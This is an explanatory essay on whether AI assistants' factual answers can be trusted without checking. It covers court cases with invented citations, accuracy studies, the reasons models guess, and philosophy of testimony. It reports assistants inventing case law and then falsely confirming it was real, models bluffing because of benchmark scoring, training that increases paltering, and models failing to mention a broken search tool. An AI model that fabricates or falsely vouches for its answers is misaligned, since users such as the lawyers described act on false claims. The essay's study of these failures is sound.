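# Can an AI assistant's answers be trusted without fact-checking, and what does a second query add?

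## What counts as checking an AI answer?

An AI assistant is a chat product built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. People ask assistants factual questions about medicine, law, history and household repairs. Usually nothing on the screen shows whether an answer is true, but a person in doubt can easily ask again or ask a different assistant. A second query is any further question put to an AI system to check a first answer. Its value depends on how these systems err individually and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. It also depends on older problems in philosophy and probability about when to believe what we are told and how much it means when two sources agree.

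Two court cases make a good starting point, because in both of them judges went back afterwards and established what was true.

### Mata and Noland

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by a treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) that "the chatbot complied by making them up". Six of the decisions that Mata's side submitted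 to the court did not exist.

Schwartz did ask ChatGPT about the cases, including whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the commercial legal databases. It is less clear when he asked. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases in court, but his later declaration put the exchange after the judge had threatened sanctions, by which time he distrusted the answer. Judge Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the papers, and their firm. On either account, the second query produced a firm yes about a case that no court had decided. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself and testified that he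 "couldn't find it", but he put it before the court anyway, supposing that it might be unpublished or hard to get.

The other lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used several AI systems when appealing a California employment case. He wrote first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors, but did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the sentences attributed to them. One quotation, attributed to the 1989 decision *Heckert v. MacDonald*, condemned "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. The court fined Mostafavi $10,000. It also remarked that the opposing lawyers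 seemed not to have noticed the fabrications until the judges raised them.

*Noland* is limited evidence against second queries because the judges did not say what Mostafavi asked the other platforms or what they returned. The other models may have failed to flag the false quotations, or Mostafavi may have overlooked their warnings.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in cases where AI-invented material turned up. It listed 2,334 cases on November 23, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The quarterly count fell through 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second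 and 376 in the third, with 117 logged so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

A case enters the database only if somebody noticed the fabrication and a court dealt with it, so the total gives no error rate and leaves out whatever went undetected. Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for citations that lead nowhere and found no spike (*A Typology of Typos*, 2026). The first reason they offer is that people were already bad at citation, which makes AI's contribution hard to pick out.

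### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit an enormous amount of writing, and further training makes it more likely to produce answers that people rate as helpful or that tests mark as correct. These numbers store what the model has learned as tendencies to continue a text one way rather than another. Many newer assistants use the same process to generate lengthy working before the answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes.

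No step in that loop involves looking anything up. A request for a precedent calls for a case name, a volume and page, a court and a year, and the model can supply a plausible item for each whether or not they belong together. *Varghese* followed much the same pattern. The volume it cited exists, but the page falls within a different case, and the docket number belongs to yet another. Two of the three judges named on the panel sit on the court in question, and the third sits on a different one. Lawyers most want an authority when few or no real ones fit their request, and the California Court of Appeal cited another court's observation that invented ones are more likely in that situation.

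Repeated runs can differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. Each token affects those that follow, so one early pick can change the rest of the answer. The runs will mostly agree if the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, but they may give different names if it spreads the probability over a dozen invented case names. Answers can also change with the wording of the question or earlier messages in the chat, and the company may have changed the model between runs.

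When an AI assistant searches the web, it writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software gives the model text from those pages to work from along with the question. This helps a good deal, but the search can find the wrong page, the page can be false, or the model can misreport it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still invented things, at rates of 17% to 33%.

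Internet search can also make it hard to tell a source from an AI summary of one. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done at age 11. Her written record referred three times to an appeal decision, *R v J*, that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error had not affected the outcome. If the Guardian is right, she may have mistaken the AI response for a source.

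### Six kinds of check

A person who doubts an answer can respond in roughly six ways. This section tries most of them on the *Varghese* citation.

1. **Asking again in the same chat.** The new question goes in underneath the old exchange, so the model generates its reply from a text that already contains its first answer. Schwartz's question about whether "the other cases you provided" were fake was a check of this kind.
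2. **Asking afresh.** The user opens a new chat with the same assistant and leaves the first answer out. The earlier text no longer steers the reply, but the same model, with the same training, produces it.
3. **Asking another model.** The user takes the question, or the answer, to an assistant from a different developer, as Mostafavi did. The training differs, although developers draw on much of the same public writing.
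4. **Asking a model that searches.** The assistant retrieves documents and judges the claim with them in view. For American case law, the non-profit Free Law Project lets users connect several assistants to CourtListener, its database of court records.
5. **Opening the source.** The user finds the document and reads it. The copy has to come from somewhere other than the AI. When Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and the *Varghese* excerpt cited further cases that did not exist either. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* settled the matter from its own records.
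6. **Running a calculation or a test.** The user redoes the sum, runs the code, measures the wall. Searching the text of *Heckert* for the word "frivolous" takes seconds and exposes the false quotation without any knowledge of law.

Asking the AI again, asking in a new conversation, and asking another model are closed-book checks if the AI assesses the claim using only what it learned in training, without consulting any documents. Opening the source and running a test are grounded checks because they compare the claim with something outside the AI's own output. Asking a model that can search falls between the two. The model draws on real documents, but a user who reads only the reply sees only the model's account of them.

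Grounding is not enough either, because each check catches only certain kinds of mistake. Hicks sorts AI's legal mistakes by what catches them. Looking up the citation catches a case that doesn't exist. Reading the case carefully catches one that doesn't support the point, and a citator (a service that tracks later rulings) catches one that another court has since overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client will spot an argument that quietly concedes something. In *Noland*, most of the citations would have passed a lookup because the cases were real.

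Errors can also remain after a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in his side's brief. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

The free lookup page on CourtListener checks one citation at a time, so someone who pastes in a whole brief learns about only the first citation and may assume the rest are fine. The user is also trusting the database, which might have gaps. Each check relies on something that nobody has checked on this occasion, a difficulty known as the regress of checking.

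### Believing an answer and relying on it

Believing an answer means taking it as true, and relying on it means acting on it. People often do both, but belief depends on the evidence, while reliance also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone can be nearly certain that an assistant has correctly identified a mushroom as edible and still decline to eat it.

People also rely on AI answers without believing anything very definite about them. Peter LoDuca, who signed Schwartz's filing under penalty of perjury, had read it for style and grammar but looked at none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years. Mostafavi had not read his briefs after ChatGPT enhanced them, so he could hardly have believed any particular quotation it had added. The California Court of Appeal addressed this reliance when it said that no lawyer should file a citation, from AI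 or any other source, without having personally read and verified it.

Three terms help in judging what a check adds to belief.

A **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a street is wet on 95 in 100 mornings after a rainy night, and on 5 in 100 after a dry one because of street cleaning. A wet street is then 19 times as probable if it rained, so it is good evidence of rain. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change how probable the claim is. ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real should have persuaded Schwartz only to the extent that ChatGPT would have replied differently about an invented case. If it tended to say yes to real and invented cases alike, the ratio was close to 1, however firm the wording. His failed search for the case was much better evidence, because a published federal appeals decision appears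 in most case-law databases and an invented one should appear in none.

**Calibration** is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. An assistant may express confidence as a percentage or only through its tone, and ChatGPT sounded certain when it said that *Varghese* "does indeed exist".

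Sources have **independent errors** if, once the truth is fixed, one source being wrong makes another no more likely to be wrong. The definition holds the truth fixed because accurate sources agree simply by being right, as two good watches do. Two watches set from the same slow clock also agree, but their errors are not independent. Error correlation measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. A shared failure is a question on which every source consulted is wrong. The person asking can notice a problem if the wrong answers differ, but identical wrong answers look the same as agreement on the right one.

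## How often are AI answers wrong, and can the user tell which?

Six tests published in 2026 put the share of wrong or inadequate answers from AI assistants anywhere from 0% to 57%.

One of the six tests concerns health. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports on a BMJ Open study that put 50 questions to each of five assistants. Two concern voting in the United States. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six free models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Two more concern news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) covers six assistants answering questions drawn from the same day's BBC reports, and Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude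 and Grok. The last concerns money. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test of 17 current models by Saturn, a British AI firm whose customers are financial advisers.

| Test | Date | Material | Counted as a failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open, via BMJ Group | Answers from February 2025 | 250 health answers | Could steer a lay user towards harm or useless treatment | 50% |
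| States United | Answers from January and February 2026 | 402 answers to voters' questions | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Stanford HAI | Answers from February 2026 | 12,600 multiple-choice answers on the day's news | Wrong option | 12% |
| Forum AI | Published by May 2026 | Answers to over 3,100 news questions | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Answers from June 2026 | 900 English answers to ordinary voters' questions | False, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
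| Saturn, via Randall | Published September 2026 | 121 money questions, each run five times per model | Any required item wrong or missing | 57% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what each team counted as a failure. States United counted only verifiable factual errors, so it did not count omissions, even though ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Google also switched partway through from written summaries to lists of links, which contain no statements to check. But ChatGPT kept writing prose, and its error rate fell to zero from 8.2% the previous autumn.

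De la Fuente and colleagues did count omissions, and in their English results 16% of answers were right on the main point but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, while 12% were outdated or false. Saturn used a stricter standard, failing any answer that lacked a single required figure, rule, warning or deadline. More than half of its failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or three to four of every hundred answers overall. The strict standard is defensible because a missing deadline can harm someone as much as a wrong one, but "wrong most of the time" is a poor summary of Saturn's findings.

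The same answers can produce very different failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections in Forum AI's test contained a factual error. The failure rate rose to 90% when bias and choice of sources also counted.

Error rates also depend on the questions asked. The BMJ Open researchers wrote prompts meant to "strain" the assistants towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49 of the 250 answers (19.6%) were highly problematic, and 40 of those 49 came from open-ended prompts, which usually called for a list.

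Those assistants were also old by the time the results came out in April 2026, because the researchers had collected the answers in February 2025. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a November 2026 study of advice on one wrist injury, found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers. All eight answers came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the eight met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Questions about a single injury are probably easier than prompts written to mislead, so progress accounts for only part of the gap between the two studies.

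Searching the web replaces some kinds of error with others. The best system in the Stanford news test, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right option 95.6% of the time on stories too new to appear in any training data. Of all 1,497 wrong answers, 39% occurred because the assistant failed to find relevant material, and another 33% because it relied on a page on the same theme that reported something different. An assistant that found the right page nearly always read it correctly. In one case, the BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the assistant found an English industry page giving 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five regional services.

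Multiple-choice tests overstate an assistant's accuracy because the right answer is among the options. When the Stanford researchers had the assistants answer without options, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study that built on an earlier BBC study, measured more than factual error. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked direct quotations, sourcing, context and whether the answers separated opinion from fact. They concluded that assistants routinely misrepresent the news, whatever the language, country or product.

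The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began publishing its own benchmark in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading assistants every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on contested questions. Many answers were reliable, and no assistant repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the assistants repeatedly presented old figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying throughout it. Some answers also changed from day to day.

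### Where things stand in late 2026

The most useful figures over time come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. In 2025 it checked answers to real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major false claim in 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, the older model. The rate was 11.6% for the standard version of GPT-5 and 4.8% for the version that generates reasoning before it answers.

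OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its reasoning version made a major error in 5.8% of answers, compared with 7.3% for the earlier GPT-5 model, according to Aigazine's report of figures from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). But OpenAI's first chart gave 4.8% for that earlier model. The prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed between the two measurements, so figures from different rounds can't be compared directly.

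More recent results compare models. On deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by more than 60% on medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30% on the others. GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, made substantially fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard prompts don't describe ordinary use. It also used an AI model with web access to grade the August tests, so false claims that the grader missed weren't counted.

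Outside testers have found large differences in accuracy between assistants. Forum AI found a factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. In the June voting test, which used free default models, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate English answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Saturn found that free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time.

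A reasonable guess is that a leading assistant that searches the web makes a serious error in a few of every hundred answers to everyday questions. This guess is based on absolute error rates from 2025 models and on OpenAI's account of improvement since then. The chance of an inadequate answer is several times higher for questions about tax, benefits or voting rules, where a usable answer must include every condition.

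### Why a model guesses

In May 2025 researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to argue that training makes some falsehoods nearly inevitable and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards them.

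The argument about training starts with birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but nothing about a person's name or career indicates the day they were born. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), gives a rough minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts the text missed altogether. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on their list only once has probably missed many others.

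Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Sort them with the model by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

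where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a well-calibrated model mis-sorts 15% of the pile, at least about 30% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has no way to produce only the true ones.

A model could avoid all such errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then fail at its initial training task, which is to match the language in the training text. The bound therefore applies to models that have had only this initial training. It gives no error rate for a finished assistant, which has been trained further and may be able to look up the birthday.

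Further training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage it. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model tuned to score well will guess every time. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main tests this way, because they think adding a few specialised tests for invented facts won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

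Models differ in how readily they bluff, which fits the view that training can change it. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. ChatGPT and DeepSeek always gave some, but 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were invented, depending on the set of answers. OpenAI has also tested models on tasks that need a web search when the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

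### Does anything in the answer mark the wrong ones?

Tone is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the BMJ Open study, the assistants answered confidently throughout, with few caveats, and refused only two of 250 questions. Saturn found the same fluent, authoritative tone in right and wrong answers. If an assistant sounds sure in 98 of every 100 right answers and 96 of every 100 wrong ones, a sure tone has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, which means it raises the odds that an answer is right by only 2%. De la Fuente and colleagues found a pattern of "false certainty" on the questions that needed a caveat because the rule had recently changed or depended on the voter's circumstances.

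An AI's answer can fail to show how uncertain the model was. Suppose someone asks for a birthday that the training text never mentioned. A well-calibrated model would give each date about a 1 in 365 chance, which accurately reflects its lack of information. The software then picks one date and displays it, so the user reads "15 June" with no sign that 364 other dates were about as probable. Kalai and Vempala argue that a model can be well calibrated and still invent things in this way. They add that the further training developers use to reduce invention tends to make calibration worse.

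A user can ask the assistant to put a percentage on its answer, but the percentage is also generated text, and nothing in the basic process ties it to the model's underlying probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and others as evidence that a model's replies to questions about its own answers carry some information about whether they are correct, so a stated confidence may help. But without a record of how often that model's "90%" answers to similar questions turn out right, the user doesn't know how much to rely on the figure. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of those answers would be wrong and would look the same as the rest.

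Bluffs are often detailed, though readers tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a student who guesses at a date and writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". They asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a specific title and year, and all three got both wrong. The invented *Varghese* citation was just as specific. Detail also gives an answer more chances to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

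Missing citations are a better warning. In the voting test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete and accurate, compared with 63% of all answers in English and Spanish combined. Citations were missing more than three times as often from flawed answers as from good ones, probably because the assistant hadn't searched. The presence of citations is much less reassuring. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the number or type of sources cited, and Forum AI gave Claude its highest average score for source quality even though 41% of Claude's answers contained an error.

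### What an average says about one answer

Suppose an assistant gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 60% of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is 6.9%, which is much too high an estimate for the easy questions and much too low for the hard ones. To judge how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, a user needs to know which kind of question it is.

Error rates in the voting test varied widely by question. About 12% of the English answers were outdated or false, but on four questions, seven to nine of the 12 answers across both languages were. One of these questions was about Arizona, where voters in 2026 have five calendar days after Election Day to correct a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. Many answers to a Minnesota question were also outdated.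 Any adult US citizen has been able to witness an absentee ballot there since 2024, but these answers still limited witnesses to registered Minnesota voters and notaries.

Both rules had been stable and well documented before they changed. That may be the worst case for an AI assistant, because years of once-accurate pages about the old rule remain online and in the training text, and only a few describe the new one. Breaking news is also risky because there may be nothing reliable to find yet. Full Fact found that Grok had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

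AI assistants are more likely to get local rules wrong when most of what has been written covers somewhere else, as with the four nations of the United Kingdom. Obscure facts are risky for the same reason birthdays are. Numerical questions combine several conditions, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The models Saturn tested passed 54% of the time on general financial literacy but only 12% on problems that combined several tax rules and needed precise figures. Even Claude Opus 5 failed two-thirds of those tax problems. The language of the question also matters. Answers to voters' questions were complete and accurate 71% of the time in English but 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out information.

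The safest questions are about things that many independent writers have described in the same way for years, such as the boiling point of water or the plot of *Hamlet*. Questions about well-known falsehoods are also fairly safe. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on familiar claims of election fraud and similar controversies, the models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers. They did better on specific past claims, which journalists had checked at length, than on vaguer worries about voting machines or ballot collection. By contrast, NewsGuard's *New report ranks chatbots by performance as average fail rate doubles* (2025) found that ten assistants repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, though NewsGuard used different claims and older models.

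A small mistake in a question is more likely to mislead an AI assistant than a well-known falsehood is. The Stanford researchers changed one detail in each of a set of news questions, such as who had said something, and left the rest plausible. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Models that noticed the mistake didn't always answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly.

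Asking a narrow question can make the answer less likely to omit something important. Utah's mail ballots ask for four digits of an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about that rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Only 9 of 36 answers to their broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot without them could still count.

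## May one believe an answer without first checking the source?

A traveller asks a stranger the way to her hotel, he tells her it is three blocks down the road, and she sets off. She knows nothing about him and hasn't checked his answer, yet most people would think her belief reasonable. Philosophers use the word testimony for any spoken or written statement that someone else bases a belief on. Most of them agree that people gain knowledge this way, but they argue about how and when (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). If an AI answer is testimony too, whatever entitles the traveller to believe the stranger may also entitle a user to believe the assistant.

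### Two views of testimony

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. Those reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as what the hearer has seen, remembers or can work out. The view goes back at least to David Hume. In 1748 he wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, but he thought its force comes from experience, which teaches us that facts usually match what witnesses report.

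Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* traces this right to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, who called it the principle of credulity. Reid thought that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. We rely on our eyes without first proving them reliable, and he saw no reason to hold testimony to a stricter standard. In 1993, Tyler Burge argued more abstractly that an intelligible message appears to come from a rational source, and that we may presume such a source is presenting the truth unless something suggests otherwise.

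The best argument for default trust is that people have checked very little of what they know. They know their own birthdays, for example, because their parents told them. C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume that nobody has time to check enough history, medicine and biology in person to establish that testimony is generally reliable, and that checking it through other people's word would be circular. The case of small children also supports default trust. A three-year-old surely learns things from her parents, but she hasn't lived long enough to collect evidence that they are reliable.

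One objection is that trusting by default looks like gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives two cases. In one, a reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In the other, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees visiting aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to describe tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt either text but would still be foolish to believe it.

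Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a more modest reductionism that avoids Coady's objection. She agrees that nobody can show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but argues that a hearer only needs reason to trust this speaker about this matter. The hearer needs reason to think that the speaker is sincere and that she is competent, meaning that if she sincerely says such a thing, it will be true. Hearers usually assess both without noticing, by working out why the speaker would say what she said. They may take sincerity for granted as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit. They may also presume competence on matters that people almost always get right, such as their own name, where they work or what they had for breakfast, but on subjects that people often get wrong, Fricker requires them to know something about the speaker.

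That account handles the traveller's case fairly well, since people usually know their own neighbourhood. Critics reply that she has no evidence that this man is local or honest. They also cite psychological studies suggesting that people are poor at spotting falsehoods, which would make the alertness Fricker asks for less useful, though other researchers dispute that reading of the studies. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, because some non-reductionists also require the hearer to watch for signs of trouble.

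### Is anyone telling the user anything?

If one person asks a friend who the 39th president of the United States was, and another asks ChatGPT, both may be told that it was Jimmy Carter. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, uses this example to show why it is natural to call the AI's answer testimony. Both people read or hear a sentence, understand it and believe it. Lackey's account of testimony allows this because it requires the speaker's statement to be reliable, but doesn't require the speaker to know or believe it.

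Most accounts require more of a speaker, usually a belief, an intention to inform, or responsibility for what she has said. In a talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023), Fricker argued that ChatGPT produces "fake testimony", which does what its makers want by mimicking an act of communication. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue from responsibility, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what he said. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine can't assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for anything.

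They draw a comparison with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A person who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is nearby. The evidence is the correlation between squawks and red things, not the parrot's word. Fricker made the same distinction in 1994, when she argued that knowledge gained by treating speakers as barometers does not count as knowledge from testimony.

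On this second view, an AI answer is an instrument reading. Iizuka takes the conditions for trusting an instrument from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it does. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant produces sentences about anything, whereas a thermometer measures one quantity and its maker can test it against a standard. "Reliable" therefore has no single meaning for an assistant, as the gap between the leading models' results on general financial literacy and on tax problems showed.

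Some philosophers take neither side. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions, and propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think "scientific instrument" and "expert" may both apply to AI. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, grants that current AI systems are probably not testifiers but recommends reasoning about them as if they were when the resemblance is close enough for the question at hand.

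Iizuka's own suggestion is the most useful to someone reading an answer. It concerns how the reader interprets the answer. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 and concludes that it is nearly two has interpreted the reading, and a reader can interpret an assistant's sentence in the same way. If she reads that only registered voters may witness a Minnesota ballot, she might conclude merely that the claim appears on many web pages, which would be true.

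### The "bullshit" argument

A third group of philosophers thinks both descriptions give the machine too much credit. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, uses the word in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to steer people away from it. A language model generates likely continuations of a text, and the paper argues that nothing in it could care whether they are true.

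Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, explains why the difference matters to a listener, using the example of a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If he claims three hours, a listener who knows his habit learns that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about his night. Landes concludes that people should use AI where they can then verify the result themselves, for example by checking whether code runs or a moral argument holds up.

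The argument is weakest where it moves from how the text is produced to what a reader can infer from it. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, but its reading is still evidence of it. The friend's "three hours" is worthless as evidence because he would have said it however long he had slept, so its likelihood ratio is 1. We have to measure whether an AI's answers are like that. In the June voting test, the best models were right far too often for their answers to be unrelated to the truth.

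Not every model responds as a bullshitter would. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models answered confidently and accurately when given evidence that fitted the question, and showed low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth, although the models departed from the rules of probability in other ways, and the result applies more to models given a document than to closed-book answers.

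*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) takes the charge further, claiming that truth is not a relevant criterion for a language model's output and that, strictly speaking, such models cannot "make mistakes". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives the better account. ChatGPT puts together English expressions, which get their content from the rules of English, whatever is or isn't going on inside the machine. Its statement that *Varghese* was a real case was therefore false, and that kind of failure matters to the person asking.

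The argument still holds where the model has nothing to go on. The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai were like the friend's three hours. Training can make the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave an assistant facts about a feature, marked as positive, negative or unknown, and compared them with the assistant's claims. It also looked for empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Training on human ratings consistently increased every kind of bullshit it measured. If training can increase the amount of bullshit in a model's answers, that amount can differ between models and between subjects.

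### Sincerity, competence and blame

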